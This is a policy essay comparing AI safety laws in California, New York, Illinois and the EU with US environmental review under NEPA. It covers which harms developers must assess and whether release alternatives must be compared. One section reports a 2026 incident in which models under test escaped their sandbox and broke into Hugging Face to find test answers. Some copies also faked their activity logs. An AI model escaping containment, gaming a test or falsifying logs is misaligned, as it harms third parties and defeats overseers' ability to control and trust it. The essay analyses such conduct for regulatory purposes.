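The case for earlier assessment is strongest for internal use. Moving the full assessment from June 1 to March 3 would require no forecasting and no new kind of test. The main drawback is that staff might wait about four weeks for a model they now use as soon as it works, since the Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. In a competitive industry, companies would resist even that delay.

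## Which harms must be assessed

An earlier assessment would help only against the harms it covers. California, New York and Illinois limit their laws to sudden disasters above a fixed size. The EU's definition sets no minimum size and covers many more kinds of harm, but companies must assess only four of them in every case.

### Catastrophic risk in the state laws

California's SB 53 is about "catastrophic risk". According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the term means a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on a set scale. That scale is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

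1. gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
3. evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature did not specify how likely a "material" risk has to be. Suppose a company puts the chance of a $5 billion disaster at 1 in 10,000 a year. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, but the disaster would be five times the legal threshold. Companies could reasonably disagree about whether that risk is material.

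The harm thresholds are precise, but they produce odd results near the cutoff. An explosion that seriously injures 51 people meets the threshold, while one that kills 50 does not. Property can be intangible, so stolen money counts and destroyed data probably does too, but lost share value does not. If a hack costs a bank $300 million to repair and its market value then falls by $5 billion as a result, only the $300 million counts towards the threshold.

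The limit to a "single incident" came from a change during drafting. An earlier version of the bill covered "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" but required more than 100 victims, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Legislators halved the required number of victims and dropped the words that would have covered harm done in stages.

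The state laws cover hacking by a model, but their condition on human oversight also largely excludes hacking by people with a model's help. In the earlier hospital scenario, a criminal gang uses a model to lock patient records for ransom. If gang members direct each stage, the model is acting under human oversight, so the attack falls outside the second item however much damage it does.

Three exclusions narrow the definition further. A risk does not count if it comes from information people can already find in a substantially similar form outside AI models, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from using the model with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion for public information is the hardest to apply. The steps for growing a dangerous microbe may be scattered over 40 published papers, and a model that puts them in order and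 corrects a novice's mistakes arguably gives the novice something the papers do not.

The yearly review of SB 53 by California's Department of Technology does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so the legislature would have to revisit that definition on its own initiative. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom, however, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

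The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) and in the act of the Illinois General Assembly match those in California's law. New York also copied California's rule on share value, and it limits its law to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. The useful difference is that New York's new office, from 2028, and Illinois's emergency management agency, from 2029, must include any recommended updates to the law in their yearly reports, so either could propose a wider definition.

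### Systemic risk in the EU

Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which Samwald and colleagues reproduce in the Code of Practice, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, from the developer to the businesses that build on the model and their customers.

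The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or sum of money, does not require the harm to come from a single incident, and applies whether or not a human supervised the model. But a company can more easily dispute whether a harm is "significant" than whether it exceeds a numerical threshold, such as 50 deaths.

Every signatory of the Code must assess four risks:

1. *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.* The model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier for malicious people to obtain.
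2. *Loss of control.* Humans could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
3. *Cyber offence.* The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks that people direct.
4. *Harmful manipulation.* The model could help distort what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers.

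The state laws don't list manipulation. The EU's other three harms overlap with the states' list but are broader, because none has a minimum amount of damage.

Companies draw further risks from a longer list, similar to one OTA could have used, with five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples include public mental health, privacy, discrimination, freedom of expression, the environment, animal welfare, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. They also include illegal or hateful content, such as sexual images of children and intimate images shared without consent.

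The company itself decides which risks on the longer list are systemic and need the full analysis, so the list is less demanding than it looks. To qualify, a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, significant for the EU market and able to spread at scale. The first condition will probably exclude the most risks. Much smaller models can produce discriminatory text or leak personal data, so a company can argue that these harms are not specific to the most capable models. The Code then lets it skip the full analysis of them, even if its own model has 500 million users and the smaller one has 5,000.

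The company does have to interpret the list in good faith, and the Code requires the Model Report to describe how it identified its risks. The AI Office can therefore ask why a subject is missing. In effect, the company must consider each subject and be ready to explain leaving it out, which is useful but much less than a duty to study it. The public evidence suggests that the four compulsory risks dominate. In its system card for Grok 4.20, xAI reported its risk tests in exactly those four areas.

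### What NEPA covers

NEPA does not require an environmental impact statement (EIS) to study everything a project will do, so the AI laws are less narrow by comparison than they might seem. The 1978 regulations counted economic, social, cultural and health effects among those an agency should discuss, along with cumulative effects that build up from many small actions. But economic or social effects did not by themselves require an EIS. An agency had to discuss them only when it was already writing a statement and they were connected with physical effects. If a new federal road would flood a neighbourhood and ruin its shops, the EIS had to discuss the damage to the shops. But NEPA alone did not require an EIS when a federal agency moved an office and nearby cafés lost customers.

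In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court decided when NEPA requires an agency to study psychological harm. One of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania had a serious accident in March 1979 while the other was shut for refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the undamaged reactor to stay closed until the commission had decided whether it could run safely. People Against Nuclear Energy, an association of local residents, argued that restarting it would cause severe anxiety and damage the stability of nearby communities, and that NEPA required the commission to study both effects. The commission refused, but the federal appeals court in Washington, which had decided the breeder reactor case ten years before, sided with the residents.

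The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice William Rehnquist accepted that NEPA covers human health, which can include psychological health. But the statute is about the physical environment, so an effect counts only if it has a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in that environment. The residents' distress would come from knowing that an accident might happen, and a risk, Rehnquist wrote, is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world". Under this test, an agency would have to study illness caused by a reactor's noise but could leave out illness caused by fear of the reactor.

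*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) limited NEPA in another way. A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, wrote an EIS of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line. The EIS noted that the railway might lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining elsewhere, but did not study those effects fully. Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups sued, and the appeals court ruled that the board should have studied them fully.

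The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, held that NEPA did not require the board to study drilling and refining, because these were separate projects, in other places and at other times, that the board did not regulate. The railway's own effects would still count even if they occurred far away, such as polluted runoff that harms fish many miles down a river. The Court also held that judges must accept an agency's choices about what to study and in how much depth if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The three other justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason, that the board could not have rejected the railway because of the oil it would carry.

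Applied to AI, both rulings would exclude much of what people fear. A chatbot's effect on a lonely user involves no change to the physical environment. An agency that had to approve a model could also argue from *Seven County* that a bank's or an employer's later use of the model is a separate matter. The AI laws go further than NEPA here, because harm from outsiders' misuse of a model is one of their main concerns. An agency reviewing a railway may ignore the refinery it serves, but an AI developer has to consider that a terrorist might ask its model for help.

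### Five test cases

The table applies the definitions to five harms. The last column assumes that a federal agency had to approve the model, because NEPA would not otherwise apply.

| Harm | State laws | EU Code of Practice | NEPA, if an agency had to approve the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models break out of a test and hack another company | Only the risk of a far larger attack | Yes, as loss of control | No |
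| AI-run fraud takes $20,000 from each of 60,000 people | Probably not | Probably, as harmful manipulation | No |
| Large job losses | No | Only if the company finds the risk systemic | Only alongside physical effects |
| A user's suicide after conversations with a chatbot | No | Only if the company finds the risk systemic | No |
| Electricity use of training | No | Only if the company finds the risk systemic | Partly |

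**The Hugging Face intrusion.** In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. From there they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, because they had worked out that it might hold the answers to the test.

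Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released. According to Mission Local, a later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that about 700 copies of the models joined the attack and that some faked parts of their activity logs.

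California's law requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", but Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Three of the law's four types of incident require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

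KQED took the exclusion for evaluations to cover the OpenAI test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read it more narrowly. Their reading fits the wording better, because the exclusion is for tests designed to elicit deception and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking on a set task. They were less sure that the models had deceived anyone, but they wrote in July, before the investigators reported the faked logs. Snow also spoke before that report. The remaining obstacle is the requirement that catastrophic risk increased, which Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest to meet because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

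New York and Illinois use the same four types, so the result would be no clearer under their laws. New York's original 2025 text would probably have covered the incident. According to the San Francisco Public Press, it included events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even before any harm had happened. The 2026 amendment removed that wording.

SB 53 required a little more on assessing danger beforehand than on reporting incidents. OpenAI's framework had to cover internal use, so the company needed a process for a model that escapes and causes a billion dollars of damage. It did not have to assess whether a test might lead to a much smaller break-in at another company, which is what happened.

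The EU's Code, which OpenAI has signed, handles this case better. Loss of control is on its compulsory list with no minimum level of damage, so signatories have to study how a model might escape. Its weakness is that the full study is due only before release, and one of the models was unreleased. If Executive Order 14110 had still been in force, it would probably have required OpenAI to report the results of its hacking test to the federal government, but it did not require an assessment of what the test itself could do.

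Suppose copies of a model telephone 60,000 people over a year, imitate a relative in trouble, and persuade each to send $20,000. The total is $1.2 billion. The model acts alone, and the money it takes is property. Obtaining money by lying is "theft by false pretense", which California's definition includes. The only obstacle is the requirement of a "single incident", because there were 60,000 deceptions on different days. A prosecutor could argue that one coordinated operation is one incident, and courts must read the act liberally under a clause in SB 53. But a court would probably give more weight to the fact that legislators removed "scheme, or course of conduct" from the bill. The company would then have no duty to assess the risk, even though the loss exceeds the $1 billion limit.

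The EU's compulsory list does not name fraud. But the Code's description of harmful manipulation includes deception and personal targeting of large populations, and 60,000 personalised calls seem to fit it. The main doubt is whether 60,000 people are a large enough population. An environmental agency could ignore the whole operation because it changes nothing in the physical environment.

**Job losses.** Suppose a new model lets companies dismiss 300,000 customer service staff within two years. None of the states' three kinds of conduct has occurred, nobody has died in an incident, and lost wages are probably not lost property. The Code might cover the risk under economic security. The risk meets the conditions for a systemic risk unusually well, because a more capable model can replace more people and the effect spreads through every business that buys it. A company could still argue that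 "economic security" refers to matters such as supply chains, or that employers, not models, cause dismissals.

NEPA would not require a study of job losses on their own, but OTA's 1984 report *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* examined how factory automation would affect employment, education and the workplace.

If a user kills himself after months of talking to a chatbot about wanting to die, that single death is below the states' limit. Sixty such deaths in a year would also fall outside their definition, because they are separate incidents and a conversation that deepens someone's despair is not one of the three kinds of conduct it covers. The EU lists public mental health among its examples, so a signatory has to consider it. The company can then reason that less capable chatbots pose the same danger, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

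Under the EU's rules, a signatory must therefore report its model's involvement in a death within ten days, even though it may have had no duty to study beforehand how such a death could happen. Under the reasoning in the Three Mile Island case, NEPA would exclude the harm because the distress does not come from a physical change.

**Electricity.** A computing cluster that draws 150 megawatts for 100 days uses 360,000 megawatt-hours, enough to power more than 30,000 American homes for a year. The state laws do not cover this. The environment is on the EU's longer list, but a company can easily conclude that the risk is not systemic, because the consumption comes from training the model rather than from its capabilities. The AI Act separately requires developers to record a model's known or estimated energy consumption in its technical documentation, which gives the AI Office a figure for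 consumption but no account of its effects.

Electricity is the only one of the five cases in which NEPA is the strongest law. NEPA covers physical effects, such as water use for cooling and the noise and exhaust from on-site generators. Emissions from distant power plants are less certain to count after *Seven County*, because an agency could treat the plants as separate projects. NEPA can apply to a data centre that needs a federal permit or stands on federal land, but the study then covers the building, and nobody has to study the training run itself.

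### Should the definitions be wider?

Supporters of narrow definitions argue first that companies can measure what these definitions cover. A laboratory can test whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, but it has no comparable test for how many jobs the model will destroy, a number that depends on wages, interest rates and the decisions of thousands of employers.

The difficulty of measuring a harm before release is a good reason to leave job losses out of the assessment, but a poor reason to leave out harm to mental health. A developer with an earlier model already on sale can study how that model responded to users who mentioned suicide, and will have far more evidence about them than about terrorists with pathogens. A precise damage threshold doesn't make a risk measurable either, because no test can show whether a cyberattack would cost $900 million or $1.1 billion.

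They also argue that a broad assessment duty would be hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether a company has tested for weapons knowledge, but it would struggle to prove that an essay on "society as a whole" was inadequate. Disputes over scope can grow, as they have under NEPA, where the Surface Transportation Board wrote a 3,600-page environmental review and still spent years in court over what it had left out.

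So far, though, SB 53's narrow scope has not made it easy to enforce. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee concluded that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Leaving out harms such as effects on jobs does little to help a regulator who cannot judge a study of a model's weapons knowledge.

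The third argument for restraint is the burden of assessing more harms. This argument is weak for companies, because five specialists at $300,000 a year would cost $1.5 million, or 0.3 percent of the revenue that makes a company a large developer. The burden on regulators is a better reason. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. Every extra chapter in an assessment takes some of their time away from the dangers that could kill thousands. The Office of Emergency Services made a similar point about incident reports when it told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

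But critics point out that narrow definitions select harms by how suddenly they arrive. The state laws cover a model that contributes to 51 deaths in one afternoon but not one that contributes to 500 separate deaths over five years. An early study is also most useful for slow harms, because no single disaster will lead people to ask what went wrong. The old NEPA regulations included cumulative effects for this reason.

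Defenders point out that other laws deal with slow harms. Fraud is a crime, a bereaved family can sue, and labour law governs dismissals. But those laws mostly apply after the damage is done, and none of them requires a developer to study a model's likely effects before releasing it.

A more persuasive reply is that the developer is the wrong author for some of these studies. OpenAI has no special knowledge of the labour market and has a commercial interest in a reassuring forecast, so a public body like OTA should study the effects on jobs. A public body should also study the combined effect of many data centres on the power grid, which no single company can see. The argument fails for fraud and self-harm, because the developer holds the conversation records and controls the safeguards.

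Even some in the industry now accept that California's law is too narrow. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Restoring the words "scheme, or course of conduct" would be a small change that would bring the $1.2 billion fraud within the definition.

Arnold and Llerena's proposal for incident reports could be adapted to assessments of the broader harms. They argue that a law can cover a wide range of harms if its duties are light, and that lawmakers should limit the more onerous disclosures to narrow categories. NEPA already works this way, with a short environmental assessment for most cases where the significance of the effects is uncertain and a full EIS only for significant effects. Under a similar rule, a developer would write a page or two on each subject in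 the EU's longer list and publish its reasons for stopping there. It would need to write more about suicide if its own records showed thousands of users discussing it with the previous model.

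## Whether other options must be compared, including no release

A developer could study every harm on the EU's longer list and still examine only one plan, the release it already intends. NEPA also requires an agency to describe alternatives to its plan. The 1978 regulations called the comparison of alternatives "the heart of the environmental impact statement" because it set out the effects of each option side by side and gave officials and the public a basis for choosing. For example, readers who learn only that a dam will flood 400 homes cannot tell whether the agency could have avoided this. A comparison might show them that a smaller dam would flood 30 homes and supply nearly as much water.

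### What counts as a reasonable range

Under the 1978 regulations, an agency had to explore every reasonable alternative, even one outside its legal powers, and briefly explain why it dropped any others. In its 1981 guidance *Forty Most Asked Questions*, the Council on Environmental Quality explained that an option is reasonable if it is practical or feasible, whether or not the applicant likes it. When there are too many possible alternatives to study them all, examples across the full range are enough. For instance, an agency deciding how much of a forest to protect as wilderness could study seven levels, from none of it to all of it.

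The agency always had to include the no-action alternative, which for an existing activity meant continuing as before. Under the guidance, this alternative also had to account for how others would respond. For example, if refusing permission for a railway would lead a company to build a road and send its goods by truck, the no-action alternative had to include the truck traffic.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 required only a discussion of "alternatives to the proposed action". The 2023 amendments changed this to a reasonable range of alternatives. According to the law firm Steptoe's note *Congress Streamlines NEPA as Part of Debt Ceiling Package*, this codified what agencies already did, and they had always considered the option of taking no action. The new wording implies that an impact statement will include a no-action alternative but does not clearly require one.

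The act is also untidily drafted, with three slightly different provisions on alternatives in the same section, according to Legal Planet's *More Unforced Errors in the 2023 NEPA Amendments* (2024). One requires agencies to study feasible alternatives without requiring them to meet the proposal's purpose, and another applies only to conflicts over the use of available resources.

### How a comparison changed the running of a dam

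Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River in Arizona, opened before NEPA existed. Its operators released more water when demand for electricity was high, so the river in the Grand Canyon downstream rose and fell sharply every day. These swings wore away sandbars and disturbed the habitat of native fish. In 1989 the Interior Department ordered an environmental impact statement on the dam's operation.

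*Operation of Glen Canyon Dam* (1995) compared nine ways for the Bureau of Reclamation to run the dam. Under the no-action alternative, the flow could still change by about 30,000 cubic feet per second in a day. Another option would have made full use of generators that the bureau had upgraded in the 1980s, and a third would have kept the flow steady all year. The bureau preferred a middle option that limited the daily change to between 5,000 and 8,000 cubic feet per second. Between the draft and final statements, it raised that option's normal ceiling on releases from 20,000 to 25,000 cubic feet per second. Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt adopted the plan in October 1996.

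A safety test would have been of little use for the dam, because nobody thought it was about to fail. The comparison showed how much electricity the bureau would give up for each improvement in the river. The bureau still did not have to choose the gentlest flows, which would have reduced electricity generation further.

### The nearest provisions in the AI laws

None of the EU, state or federal measures on frontier models requires a company to compare release with the alternatives, including not releasing the model. The Code of Practice comes closest. Under Measure 4.2, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, a company that finds a model's risks unacceptable must reduce them before it proceeds, and may have to restrict or cancel the release. Measure 5.1 lists staged access among the possible safeguards. For example, a company could admit only vetted users at first and widen access as it learns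 from monitoring.

The company therefore has to consider other options only if its first plan fails, even when another plan would halve the risk at almost no cost. The Model Report must compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk at full abilities, but this comparison measures only what the safeguards achieve under the chosen plan.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own framework. OpenAI planned staged access to the model's most advanced hacking functions, first for a small group of testers and then for more users doing defensive work. It concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The announcement describes only the plan OpenAI chose. An alternatives section would have estimated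 how much legitimate work each option interrupted and how much risk it removed.

California's SB 53 does not require developers to compare release with other options. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy", in the text reproduced by AGORA. A company can satisfy this by explaining who reviews the safeguards and when. The transparency report summarises the assessments and their results, but not the options the company rejected. The legislature wrote in its findings that interventions in AI should balance benefits and risks, but it was describing good policy and did not require companies to do this. The New York and Illinois laws have different deadlines, formats and registration rules from California's, but neither adds a duty to compare options.

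### Comparing a new model with an old one

The Code contains one formal comparison, which lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Under Appendix 2, the company makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk.

The company first needs a "safe reference model". This can be a model that completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and whose Model Report the AI Office has received, or one that was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared in July 2025. In either case, the company must know the model in detail and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The need for detailed knowledge usually rules out a rival's model.

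The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
3. No other known difference, such as a weaker safeguard, could be expected to raise the risk materially.

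Suppose the imaginary company from the discussion of the Code released its first model to everyone, with filters. That model solved 38 percent of the day-long hacking tasks, and a year later the company has a cheaper model that solves 37 percent. If the other conditions hold, the new model counts as similarly safe for cyber offence. The company can then skip some work, including giving outside evaluators free access to the model for monitoring after release.

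Comparing the second model with the first is a sensible way to avoid repeating tests. But because both models have the same release plan, the company has learned only that the second is no more dangerous than the first, and not whether it would have been better to offer either model only to vetted security firms.

The test could also let risk grow slowly. Once the second model has completed the full process, it can serve as the reference for a third. If each new model is slightly better at hacking than the one before, every comparison may show only a minor gain, even though the tenth model is much more capable than the first. The definitions do not require the company to compare new models with the original.

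### The argument that rivals will release anyway

Companies do make claims about what would happen if they held back. OpenAI and Anthropic have written such claims into their safety frameworks.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The clause may not last, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging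 Face* (2026).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its separate document for SB 53 and the EU's Code, uses a simpler test. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not release the model until it has added enough safeguards.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) relies more openly on what rivals do. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever others did. The current policy argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic therefore no longer promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies this collective action problem as the main justification for the rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post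 by an Anthropic employee, responds to likely critics that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones.

These are no-action arguments because each depends on a claim about what would happen if the company did not release its model or kept stricter safeguards, just as the case for the railway depends on how many trucks would use the road. NEPA practice required an agency that made the truck argument to estimate the number of trucks. By the same standard, a company that points to its rivals' models would have to estimate how many attackers would switch to another model, how much that model would help them and how soon it would be available. It would also have to count the benefits in the same way, because if a rival's model would serve the attackers anyway, it would serve many of the ordinary customers too.

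OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase cannot be checked without such an estimate, but the framework does not explain how to make one. Anthropic goes further if it judges the industry's risk to be high and defends its own decision partly by pointing to other developers. Its published Risk Report must then compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors, discuss the benefits of continuing, and explain how the comparison affected its judgement. Where this reasoning plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the report.

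This is the nearest thing to a no-action analysis in either company's framework, but it does not require an estimate of what would happen if Anthropic held back, or a comparison between ways of releasing the model. It also leaves out a possible benefit of holding back. A release can push rivals to release sooner, so holding back might slow them down.

The EU and California take opposite positions on whether a developer can rely on comparisons with rivals' models. Under the EU's Code, a company need not protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little from it. California's exclusion for public information does not cover what rivals' models reveal, so a developer there cannot dismiss a weapons risk because another company's chatbot would give the same answer.

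### A worked comparison

Suppose a company has a new model that could help someone carry out a disaster costing $500 billion. The company can withhold the model, offer it only to vetted users, offer it to everyone with filters, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The figures below are invented. The benefits are what the public would gain beyond what rivals' models already provide, so withholding brings none. Withholding still leaves a small risk because those rival models exist.

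| Option | Chance of the disaster | Expected loss | Benefit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | 0.01% | $0.05 billion | $0 | –$0.05 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.05% | $0.25 billion | $1 billion | $0.75 billion |
| General access with filters | 0.2% | $1 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| Downloadable weights | 1% | $5 billion | $4 billion | –$1 billion |

Suppose the company's framework accepts any risk below 2 percent. All four options pass, so the company can publish the weights and truthfully report that the risk is acceptable. But a comparison of the options ranks general access with filters first and downloadable weights last, $0.95 billion worse than not releasing the model.

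A stricter limit would not solve the problem. A limit of 0.1 percent would rule out general access with filters, the best option in the table. A limit of 0.5 percent would rule out the downloadable weights but allow the other three options, so it would not help the company choose among them.

The same method can test an argument about rivals. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a competitor publishes the weights of a similar model, which raises the chance of the disaster to 0.8 percent even if the company releases nothing. The competitor's model also meets some of the demand, so the company's release brings smaller benefits.

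| Option after the rival's release | Chance of the disaster | Expected loss | Benefit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | 0.8% | $4 billion | $0 | –$4 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.81% | $4.05 billion | $0.3 billion | –$3.75 billion |
| General access with filters | 0.84% | $4.2 billion | $0.8 billion | –$3.4 billion |
| Downloadable weights | 1.1% | $5.5 billion | $1 billion | –$4.5 billion |

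The rival has made the world more dangerous, but general access with filters is still the best choice, and publishing the weights is still worse than withholding the model. This ranking depends on how much a second set of weights adds to the danger. If it raised the chance only to 0.82 percent, publishing would have a net value of –$3.1 billion and become the best option. An appeal to rivals can therefore be right, but figures like these are needed to show whether it is.

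### Should the law require a comparison?

The case for a legal duty to compare options rests on the fact that a developer has choices besides full release and no release. Companies can hardly dispute this, since OpenAI staged access to Astra and the Code includes staged access as a safeguard.

The options must also differ enough in their effects to be worth comparing. They often do, because a company can withdraw a model it hosts but not one that people have downloaded. For a model too weak to help an attacker, the differences may be trivial, and a page would be enough to explain why.

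The case for requiring companies to compare options also depends on a test of acceptable risk being unable to do the same job. The worked example supports this, since no limit on risk alone would have identified the best option. A limit can still rule out the worst options before a company compares the rest.

The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that companies will not compare options properly unless the law makes them. They probably discuss several launch plans in private. OpenAI's internal safety group can recommend "alternative deployment conditions" if it finds the planned safeguards insufficient. But a company counts all of its revenue when it compares plans, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people, who see only the plan the company chose.

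Finally, the duty must be affordable. Most of the testing would apply to every option, because the Code already requires tests on the version with the fewest safeguards. The company would mainly have to estimate how well each set of restrictions works.

If these steps hold, a developer should have to set out a few realistic release plans, including no release, and explain its choice. As under NEPA, the comparison alone would not require the developer to choose the safest plan.

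**Private companies choose their own aims.** An agency must consider different ways of serving the public, but a software company may simply want to sell software. This difficulty also arises under NEPA, because many impact statements concern private projects. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), a federal appeals court accepted a statement on an airport expansion in Toledo, Ohio, that covered only two options in depth, approving the plan and doing nothing. The agency did not have to study other cities in depth because the aim was to help create a cargo hub in Toledo.

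But an applicant cannot define its aim so narrowly that only its own project fits. In *Simmons v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), another appeals court rejected the impact statement for a dam meant to supply Marion, Illinois, and a nearby water district, because the Army Corps had assumed that one source must supply both and never studied separate ones. By the same reasoning, an AI company could define its aim as earning money from a programming model and compare ways of doing that, but it could not define its aim as "giving everyone the weights".

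The objection is stronger for benefits. A company is a poor judge of what its product is worth to society, and it has an incentive to exaggerate. Lawmakers could leave dollar estimates of benefits out of the duty and require companies only to describe what users would gain or lose under each plan, alongside the risks. These descriptions would not produce a single net figure, but they would show whether a small loss of convenience could remove most of the danger.

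A company can assess the no-release option without being certain what its rivals will do. It cannot see their unreleased models, and their plans may change. But OpenAI and Anthropic already treat rivals' conduct as knowable enough to justify changing their own, and the Code suggests studying the abilities of other models on the market. Where the answer is uncertain, a company can calculate the no-release option twice, under different assumptions about rivals, as in the two tables above, and see whether its choice changes.

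A harder problem is that each company would treat the others' releases as fixed. Five companies could each correctly show that their own model adds little danger, even though the five models together add a great deal. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its policy, and suggests that third parties governing all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations. No single company controls whether all five release or wait, so a public body would have to compare those two outcomes.

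The numbers in such a comparison would be guesses, but a company that declares a risk to be below 2 percent relies on the same guess. A comparison also shows how far off the guesses can be before the best option changes. In the first table, general access with filters is best if the disaster would cost between $125 billion and about $1.3 trillion. Downloadable weights are best below that range, and vetted access is best above it until the cost passes $2.5 trillion, when withholding the model becomes best. The company can therefore make a reasonable choice without knowing the exact cost, and a critic who thinks the disaster would cost $3 trillion can see that the disagreement is about the cost estimate.

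A table of dollar figures can look more reliable than it is. NEPA does not require numbers for every effect, and an AI law need not either. A company could rank its options in words and give ranges where it has evidence. Even a rough ranking would help readers if it showed that the chosen plan carries more risk than another with almost the same benefits.

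## Who judges whether an assessment is good enough

A comparison of release plans is only as good as the estimates in it, and under the AI laws the developer makes nearly all of them. Someone else can check an assessment in three respects:

1. *Completeness.* Does the document exist, and does it contain everything the law lists?
2. *Method.* Could the company's tests and reasoning have revealed the danger?
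3. *Conclusion.* Is the company right about how dangerous the model is and whether the remaining risk is acceptable?

The imaginary company's model solved 38 percent of its day-long hacking tasks. In an afternoon, a clerk could check whether the company's Model Report is complete by looking for the required samples and reasons. Checking the method requires a specialist, who might find that 38 percent is too low because the testers stopped the model after an hour on each task. The conclusion is the hardest to check because it depends partly on values. Two specialists can agree that the filters stop 95 percent of attack requests and still disagree about whether letting through the other 5 percent is tolerable.

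| Law | Completeness | Method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | AI Office | Outside evaluators the company appoints; AI Office if it investigates | Company, unless the Commission steps in |
| California | Attorney General, by suing | A court, in limited cases | Company |
| New York | New state office and Attorney General | A court, in limited cases | Company |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Yearly outside auditor | The same auditor, measured against the company's own framework | Company |
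| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Commerce Department | Nobody had to | The order required none |
| NEPA, 1978 to 2025 | Agency, then the courts | Agency, with public comments and light court review | Agency official |

### The EU's powers since August 2026

A company does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model, so the office might examine the Model Report only after the release. The European Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues, in which staff and a company discuss the company's practices, "a first tool of choice". If these talks are not enough, the Commission can use the formal powers it gained on August 2, 2026.

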